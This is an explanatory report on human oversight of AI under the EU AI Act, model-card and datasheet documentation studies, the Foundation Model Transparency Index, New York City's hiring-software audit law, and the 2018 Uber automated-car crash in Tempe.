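Even if both parties have the duty, awareness may be the wrong target. A smaller caseload might make recruiters less prone to automation bias without making them more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should require measures that make the bias less likely, although they acknowledge that scientists are still uncertain about its causes and remedies. This uncertainty may explain why legislators asked only for awareness.

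Laux and Ruschemeier also see the opposite danger. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, so providers might design systems that encourage reviewers to reject too many outputs. Applicants would suffer some of the harm, because a recruiter who distrusts a sound ranking can replace it with their own prejudices.

The 2026 amendments relaxed the more general training duty in Article 4, which had required providers and deployers of all AI systems to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Providers and deployers now need only take measures to support AI literacy, and don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The requirement to train people who oversee high-risk systems is unchanged.

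### Later dates and missing standards

The duties were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. In it, legislators blamed late technical standards and guidance, and delays in setting up national authorities.

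Systems already on the market by these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If the software company sold its first copy in November 2027, it could keep selling the same version for years without meeting Article 14, and the banks using it would have no duties under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Companies update software often, so how much the exemption weakens the Act will depend on which updates regulators treat as significant changes.

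The Act's requirements are general, so without harmonised standards on logging and oversight, each provider has to decide for itself which events to log and which interface tools are "appropriate". European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one can be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission requested standards for the Act in May 2023, and three years later legislators were still citing the delay in producing them.

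The Commission must also write guidelines on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the 2026 amendments, these must now also cover Article 26, so the Commission could use them to say whether deployers have to address automation bias. Guidance on combining the Act with product safety laws is due by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027. The amendments set no deadline for the guidelines on oversight.

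### How to show that oversight is effective

Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but sets no test or threshold. Laux and Ruschemeier treat effectiveness as the legal standard, so on their reading a provider couldn't defend itself by pointing to a warning in the manual if the warning didn't work. The provider of hiring software makes the initial judgement of whether oversight is effective. Among the high-risk uses the Act lists, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

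Failed oversight is difficult to prove afterwards. One bad shortlist could be an ordinary mistake, and automation bias becomes visible only over many decisions. Re-creating a recruiter's working conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine how the reviewers worked. Time stamps might show, for example, that a recruiter approved 40 shortlists in ten minutes. AI agents can take a long series of actions on their own, and it is less clear whether logs can prove that anyone reviewed those actions.

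In hiring, people may disagree about what counts as an error. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a provider treats a ranking as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply to a bank, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The bank's overseer may reasonably decide that such a small difference isn't evidence of unfairness. The provider's threshold doesn't settle whether the result is lawful, because EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed statistic.

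According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a deployer would need to show an inspector records that name the reviewer and set out their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, where they escalate a problem and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. An organisation chart would not be enough. These records would establish that a control exists and that someone has the power to use it, but not whether the reviewer notices errors.

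Data protection law offers a more practical test of how much a reviewer contributes. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the score was decisive for the final decision, even if a person formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight duties and still make automated decisions under Article 22. The bank might face this problem if its recruiters almost always follow the ranking, even if it had trained them well.

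The most direct way to show that human oversight is effective would be to mix known errors in among correct outputs and test whether people catch them, a kind of test that NIST's MAP 3.5 leaves unspecified. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that such testing could be the "gold standard" for dealing with automation bias, but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require it for every high-risk system. They propose a cheaper alternative, a checklist of known causes and remedies verified by psychologists. A checklist would help companies avoid obvious mistakes, but only a test can show that a particular oversight arrangement catches errors. Such tests are feasible, since Commission researchers have already run an experiment in which hiring and lending staff received biased recommendations.

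The hiring software company could insert invented applications with clear errors, such as a qualification that the system failed to extract. The test would need to be fairly large. If recruiters caught 8 of 20 errors (40%), the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. If they caught 80 of 200, the range would narrow to about 33–47%, or somewhat wider if a few recruiters did most of the reviewing. The company could spread the cost over all its customers, while each bank could run a smaller check under its own workload.

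Regulators would still have to decide what result is good enough. Under Article 14, oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks, so a system should at least produce less harm with review than without it.

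## Model cards and datasheets

Researchers proposed standard formats for documenting AI several years before the EU legally required documentation. The two best known are the datasheet, which describes a dataset, and the model card, which describes a trained model. By late 2025 each proposal had more than 2,000 citations, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025). Most studies of the two formats count what developers write in them, and only a few test whether the documents change what people do.

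### The two formats

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that the creators of a dataset write a datasheet for the people who will train models on it. They borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet describing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the format has more than fifty questions, covering a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Creators state who paid for the dataset, whether it is a sample of something larger, whether they got personal data directly from the people concerned, and which tasks it doesn't suit.

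Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to improve communication between people who create data and people who use it. For example, an engineer who learns that a set of head scans contains no children could look for scans of children before training a model.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a one- to two-page document with nine sections. Developers use it to report a model's performance overall, for different groups of people, and for combinations of those groups, such as older women. Mitchell and colleagues wanted people choosing between models to compare them on fairness as well as accuracy. They also expected cards to help regulators decide what to ask. Some companies now publish longer "system cards", which also cover the safeguards around a model.

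The card below is an invented example for the hospital's brain-scan tool, with illustrative figures.

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 2.1, March 2026. Gives each head CT scan a probability of bleeding. Includes a contact address for reporting faults. |
| Intended use | Putting urgent scans at the top of a radiologist's list. Not for ruling out a bleed without a radiologist, and not for patients under 18. |
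| Factors | Age, sex, make of scanner |
| Metrics | Share of bleeds missed; share of clear scans flagged |
| Evaluation data | 5,000 adult scans from two hospitals, of which 1,000 show a bleed |
| Training data | 60,000 adult scans from four other hospitals (see datasheet) |
| Quantitative analyses | Bleeds missed: 5% of 800 at ages 18–74, 15% of 200 at ages 75 and over, 7% overall |
| Ethical considerations | A missed bleed can be fatal. Patients did not individually consent to this use of their scans. |
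| Caveats and recommendations | No results for children. Repeat the tests after any change of scanner. |

A buyer who saw only the overall figure of 7% would not know that the tool misses bleeds three times as often in patients aged 75 or over as in younger ones. With the breakdown by age, a hospital can estimate the miss rate for its own patients. If 60% of its patients with bleeds are 75 or over, the rate should be about 11% (0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15%). The hospital could then ask for a second reading of older patients' scans.

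### What developers write and leave out

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examines model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In October 2022 the platform hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111, or about 43%, had a card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

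| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The sections that exist can also lack detail. Liang and colleagues found performance results in only 26.9% of evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but a hospital can't learn from it which patients the model fails on. The training and environmental sections became more common over time, while the others became rarer.

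*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 Hugging Face model cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% mentioned uses the model was unsuitable for, and about 20% discussed interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why the model gives a particular output. The earlier study used a different sample and different categories, so the better figures in the 2025 study don't show that documentation improved. In both studies, developers mostly described how they built the model and were less likely to include information that might persuade someone not to use it.

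These counts measure only whether developers fill in a card's nine sections, not whether anyone reads the card.

### Do detailed cards change what people download?

Liang and colleagues also ran an intervention on 42 popular models that had no card or one of 100 words or fewer. A Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for them, which averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. For comparison, the team randomly selected 92 similar models and left their pages alone.

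The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart in November 2022. For each batch, they compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, then subtracted the change among the comparison models. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes any rise or fall that affected all models equally.

In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

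Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. It is at least as likely that the second result depended on a few models that happened to become popular. The team acknowledged that its sample was small and called for larger randomised studies.

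Even a reliable increase in downloads would be hard to interpret. Software can download a model automatically, and a longer page may attract visitors who never read the section on limitations. Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a card reduces risk, because a good card should lead some people not to use the model. If a children's hospital read the invented card above and decided against the tool, the card would have worked even though it reduced downloads.

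### Do datasheets help engineers notice problems?

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, ran an experiment on datasheets with 23 people who worked with machine learning or were learning it. She gave them an imaginary project for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted software to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Everyone received 171 photographs of faces, of which about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Boyd randomly chose 11 participants to receive a datasheet as well.

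Participants spent about 25 minutes thinking aloud about whether and how to use the photographs. Boyd noted any ethical problems they raised unprompted, then interviewed them and ended by asking directly about ethical or legal issues.

Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet (64%) raised a problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one (33%). Four of the seven raised their first problem while reading the datasheet. The difference is encouraging but uncertain, because if the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. A study would need roughly 40 to 50 people in each group to have a good chance of confirming such an effect.

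By the end of the interviews, all but one participant had named an ethical problem, and that one had a datasheet but never opened it. Most of these engineers therefore already knew enough to see a problem but needed a prompt to think about it. Boyd suggests that just asking about ethical issues during a project might help a good deal, which would take far less work than answering fifty questions about every dataset.

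The recordings also show how differently people read the same document. One participant joked about much of the datasheet, treating it as irrelevant, until learning from one answer that nobody had analysed the effect on the people in the photographs. The participant then reported "starting to think other thoughts here beyond the immediate task at hand". Another took the datasheet's existence as a sign that "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired". This participant still went on to read it critically, but a busier engineer might have felt reassured and stopped there.

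There is little evidence on whether noticing problems led participants to act. Four participants, all of whom had a datasheet, suggested finding a different dataset, but one participant without a datasheet considered stopping the project. Nobody had to build or abandon anything, so the study can't show whether such concerns would persist under a deadline or an unsympathetic manager.

The study's conditions also favoured the datasheet. Boyd wrote it herself and stated that the photographs came from a mostly white and male source and that the people in them may not have agreed to publication. A company documenting its own data has less reason to be so frank. The sessions took place in July 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when participants in both groups were probably more alert than usual to racial bias in policing.

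More recent studies still focus on the content of documentation. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), for example, compared AI ethics guidelines with ten model cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models then popular on Hugging Face. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study of whether documentation changes which model people choose for a real task, or whether it reduces harm.

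### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Foundation models are large, general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, on which other companies build products. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored their developers on 100 indicators of what each company discloses. The indicators cover much of what a datasheet or model card would contain, such as sources of training data, known risks and prohibited uses. They also cover what happens after release, including how a company enforces its usage rules.

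*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the index's third edition. It was still the latest in mid-October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results in Brazil.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Source of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public information |
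| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, the index team's own research on six |

The scores of 58 and 41 aren't directly comparable, so the fall doesn't by itself show that transparency declined. Wan and colleagues kept nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, made 36 by modifying, splitting or merging others, and wrote 55 new ones. They also made some indicators stricter. A company could once earn a point for saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but must now list the abilities it specifically trained the model to improve. The companies assessed also changed, with xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba included for the first time.

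Some of the decline is real. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it had used to train its model and the carbon emitted, but in 2025 it did not. The index team contacted 23 companies, up from 19 the year before, but only seven agreed to submit reports, down from 14, and one that declined said it was too busy.

One cause of the 2024 rise was that the index team had asked companies to submit reports for the first time. On average, each company made new information public on 16.6 indicators, and some developed internal processes for producing the reports. A persistent outsider can therefore get companies to disclose more, at least for a year, but can't impose any consequence beyond a bad score. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid very low rankings but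 have little reason to aim for high ones.

Customers may have more influence. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they built their models, including data and computing. One explanation is that business customers ask about these things before they sign a contract and can buy elsewhere if they dislike the answers. However, one company that sells to businesses refused to take part, saying that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for it.

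Scores varied widely. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney share no information about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. Buyers therefore can't tell how much of a high test score came from the model having already seen the answers.

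Like the counts of cards on Hugging Face, the scores measure only disclosure, the first step of the chain. IBM's score could reflect excellent disclosure about a model with serious faults.

### Thinking or filling in a form

Some supporters of documentation argue that it is useful even if nobody reads it, because writing it makes developers think. Someone who has to state whether the people in a dataset agreed to its use may realise that nobody asked them, while there is still time to ask. The same person then uses the control, notices the problem and acts, so the chain is much shorter. Boyd notes that one aim of datasheets was to encourage dataset creators to think critically.

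The experiments barely test this argument. Boyd's participants read a datasheet that she had written, and a Hugging Face employee wrote the cards for Liang and colleagues' intervention long after the developers had made their decisions. Some companies set up internal processes for the transparency index, which is weak evidence for the argument because it shows that having to write a report can change how an organisation works. It doesn't show that any company found a fault in a model as a result.

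The opposing argument, that documentation becomes a form to fill in, has more evidence. Of the 639 environmental impact sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 (about 85%) appeared to be generated automatically by model-building tools. The figures in these sections may still be useful to readers, but no developer had to think about energy use to produce them. Developers can also copy a standard disclaimer without knowing anything about how the model fails.

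Limited resources help explain why developers take shortcuts. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes full datasheets for three heavily used datasets but concludes that limited resources made it infeasible to write them for many more. It covers the others in a shorter format, the data brief.

Software could reduce the work of documentation, but its effect on developers' thinking depends on whether it prompts them or writes the answers for them. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) proposes a tool that nudges developers to document a model and keeps the documentation traceable. With such a tool, developers still have to work out the answers themselves. A tool that also wrote the answers would fill in more sections and score higher on every measure of completeness, but it would remove developers' reason to reflect.

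Making documentation compulsory has a similar problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no organisation admit a training dataset to its registry without a datasheet. This would prevent the most basic failure, a missing datasheet, but a hurried engineer could satisfy the rule by answering every question vaguely. Liang and colleagues point out that model cards, unlike scientific papers, don't go through peer review. A registry whose staff rejected vague answers would be closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, because someone could question the writer and refuse the dataset.

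Readers outside the industry may get little from model cards or datasheets. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. A patient whose scan was misread by a model is unlikely to know that a card exists, let alone how to compare the error rates it lists.

A company could test whether writing a datasheet early changes what people build. It could randomly assign some teams to write one before collecting their data and others to write one afterward, then have independent staff look for problems in both sets of data. Because both groups would do the same paperwork, fewer problems in the first group would be good evidence that writing early made the difference.

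## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Model cards are voluntary, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish figures on some of the software they use to select staff. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The law relies almost entirely on disclosure, so it is a good test of whether disclosure makes employers accountable.

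### What employers must do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants or employees seeking promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains the scope. The job must be at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law applies to software used for early screening, even if a person makes the final choice. It doesn't apply to software that searches a bank of CVs for people to approach, because those people haven't applied.

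An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. The auditor can't have helped develop the tool or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must notify applicants who live in the city and say which characteristics the tool will assess. It doesn't have to offer them a human alternative. The vendor has no duties under the law, although it may arrange the audit.

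Civil penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement. If they are counted per tool, the maximum fines for one tool would total $547,500 a year.

DCWP can penalise an employer for using a tool without an audit or notice, but not for what the audit finds. It refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights, which enforces a different law.

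### How auditors calculate an impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines. For a tool that selects people, it is the share of a group's applicants that the tool selects, divided by the highest such share for any group. Auditors must calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

Suppose a tool screens 400 applicants, 100 from each of four groups. The figures are invented.

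| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 200 | 86 | 43% | 1.00 |
| All women | 200 | 86 | 43% | 1.00 |
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.72 |
| White women | 100 | 36 | 36% | 0.72 |
| Black women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |

The tool selects men and women at the same overall rate, and also Black and white applicants (86 of 200 in each group). But it selects Black men and white women much less often than Black women and white men, which is visible only when applicants are grouped by both race and sex.

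Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 has no such threshold. In one of DCWP's example audits, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and continue to use the tool without breaking this particular law.

When a tool scores applicants, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this comparison can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. For example, if half of 100 men and half of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of those shares is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

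### Human discretion as a way out

A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially assists or replaces" a person's discretion. Under DCWP's narrow definition, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

If a bank gives a software score 40% of the weight in its shortlisting, and a recruiter's reading of the CV and a written test 30% each, it needs an audit because the score has the most weight. If it cuts the score's weight to 30% and raises the other two to 35% each, it doesn't need one, although the software and the scores are the same. Applicants to two employers that use identical software may therefore have different protection. A person's judgment counts only if it is used at the stage where the software operates, so software that rejects people on its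 own is still covered even if a manager interviews the rest.

The EU requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whereas in New York enough human discretion can remove the duty to test the system at all. Wright and colleagues accept that this may encourage employers to rely less on software. That would be a reasonable tradeoff if recruiters judged applicants independently of the score, but a recruiter who sees a low score first may read the CV less generously. The score could then decide most cases even if it officially counts for only 30% of the decision. Researchers can test whether human reviewers correct biased recommendations, but the rule doesn't require employers to do so.

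Employers judge for themselves how much weight a score has. When Wright and colleagues emailed the employers in their study, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Some employers said on their websites that they did not rely solely on such tools, but that doesn't exempt them if the score still has the most weight.

The audit may also miss what the recruiter does. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) point out that the rules leave open whether an auditor should examine the software alone or the whole decision process. An audit of the software alone can't show whether recruiters reduce its bias or add their own.

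### What researchers found on employers' websites

Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any errors.

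Only 18 employers (5%) had published an audit, 13 (3%) had posted a notice, and 11 had done both. The students often gave up after clicking through more than 15 pages. Two of the audits are known only because the employers sent them in.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer might have no published audit because it doesn't use such a tool, has decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool isn't covered, doesn't know about the law, is still looking for an auditor, or has withheld a bad result. The students could also have missed some notices, because employers can send them by email and the students didn't submit applications. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

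The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the search took place only a few months after enforcement began. But Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) also found few audits in a longer search, described in *Auditing the Audits*. They spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits and covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applications, but comparing the two figures exaggerates the gap, because software that only stores applications needs no audit.

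### What the published audits show

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, which they summarise, people in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditing firms also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. This suggests that employers publish favourable results more readily, although the interviews can't show how often employers withhold results.

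Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits in their larger sample had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is more consistent with the earlier count of nine low ratios in 386 (2.3%) than it seems, because each audit contains many ratios. If low ratios occurred at random at that rate, about four in ten audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, because the groups can be very small.

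Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and employers aren't allowed to use software to guess it. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, its selection rate for women would be 45 out of 150 and the ratio 0.60. Using this kind of worst case, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could really be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%.

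Some audits revealed little about the employer that published them. The rules allow several employers to pool their data, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer publishing the audit. Employers without enough data may use test data instead, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores tend to give every group about the same result, even if the real tool is biased.

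### The city's enforcement

DCWP relies mainly on complaints, but an applicant who got no notice is unlikely to know that a tool was used. The appeals in NIST's framework have the same weakness. DCWP also asks complainants for the tool's name and type.

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law and published the results in December 2025. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on employers.

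A technology vendor's blog, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives figures from the audit. DCWP received two complaints in two years. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to report a violation, and only three reached the right place. DCWP reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same companies. If the blog reports these figures accurately, many employers were breaking the law or appeared to be, and the small number of complaints did not show that employers were complying.

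DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to DLA Piper, these include staff training, written procedures, better routing of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration could help DCWP test an employer's claim that its software has little influence on hiring decisions, which DCWP can't do by looking at the employer's website.

Whether DCWP can carry this out depends partly on money. In March 2026 an official said that a complaint under any of the agency's laws took six months to become an investigation, according to Streetsblog New York City's *Mamdani’s Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch* (2026). The mayor has since given the agency more money and staff, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among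 the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

The law's basic requirements appear not to have changed. In August 2026, DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* described the same duties and still had a note that DCWP "will begin enforcement" in July 2023.

### Whether the law reduced discrimination

For the law to reduce discrimination, an audit of a biased tool would have to reveal the bias, the employer would have to publish it, and someone would have to respond. Applicants could avoid the employer, but they would lose a chance of a job, and the tool would treat the remaining applicants as before. A regulator or a court could act, or the employer could replace the tool. Even then, discrimination would fall only if the replacement, which might be a recruiter, was less biased. Employers don't have to publish impact ratios for decisions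 made without software, so nobody can compare those decisions with the tool's.

Neither Wright and colleagues nor Gerchick and colleagues measured discrimination before and after the law. Wright and colleagues conclude that null compliance makes it impossible to know whether discrimination has fallen, risen or become harder to detect. Comparing successive audits doesn't solve the problem, because the reports often didn't show whether the software or the data had changed. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 reports corresponding to 13 of the 25 from 2023.

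Researchers could instead send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and compare New York with similar cities that have no such law. They would need results from before July 2023 to separate the law's effect from differences that already existed between the cities.

### Fixing the law

The law's defenders can point out that it was a first attempt. In *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), the New York City Public Advocate, the city's elected watchdog, calls it "first-in-the-nation". The law created work for independent auditors and gave researchers their first sizeable collection of audits. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think it may do the most good by making employers consider whether they need these tools. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs.

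Many of the faults also look fixable. Wright and colleagues propose that the law should cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place. Both changes would make missing audits much easier to interpret.

Critics have a stronger argument about incentives, which a better definition alone wouldn't change. An employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. Federal law still applies to automated hiring decisions, although the responsible agency withdrew its guidance on them in 2025, according to Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026). A lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines, so a cautious employer might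 prefer to publish nothing. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, and note that employers have no "safe harbour", a legal protection for those that publish honestly. Such protection would encourage disclosure, but could also leave rejected applicants with less chance of compensation.

Since January 2026, an Illinois employer violates civil rights law if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. The employer must also tell employees that it uses AI. An employer can't avoid liability by giving the software's score slightly less weight than an interview if the software still has a discriminatory effect. Someone would still have to detect that effect, and New York's audits would help with this if they had complete data and a regulator read them.

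## Two car crashes in which a driver was meant to supervise the automation

A person supervising an automated car may have only seconds to catch an error. Two fatal US crashes provide detailed evidence about this kind of oversight, because investigators and lawyers obtained records of what the cars and drivers did. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an automated car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old pedestrian. In Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, a Tesla running its Autopilot driver-assistance system killed Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Prosecutors charged Uber's driver but not Uber, whereas a jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

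### Tempe: the last six seconds

The fullest account of the Tempe crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat. Uber's rules required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency.

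Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March, the car was travelling at about 44 mph under street lights. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
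| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
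| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control at 39 mph | Starts steering left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software wasn't designed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it also discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't calculate that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

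Uber had also limited what the system did in an emergency, which it defined as one that required braking harder than about 0.7 g. The software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the operator took over. If hard braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gently, without trying to lessen the impact. Uber said it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. This design made Vasquez the main protection in an emergency, but the car didn't tell her when the one-second wait began.

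An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late. About 19 minutes earlier, Vasquez had taken control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. This alert would have given her less than half that time, though people may react faster when they see a pedestrian. The classification errors over the previous four seconds probably mattered more than the lack of an alert in the last second.

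The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking might have prevented Herzberg's death, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. The companies had been concerned that their radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands. They solved both problems after the crash. In Volvo's simulations, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

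### One operator and an unwatched camera

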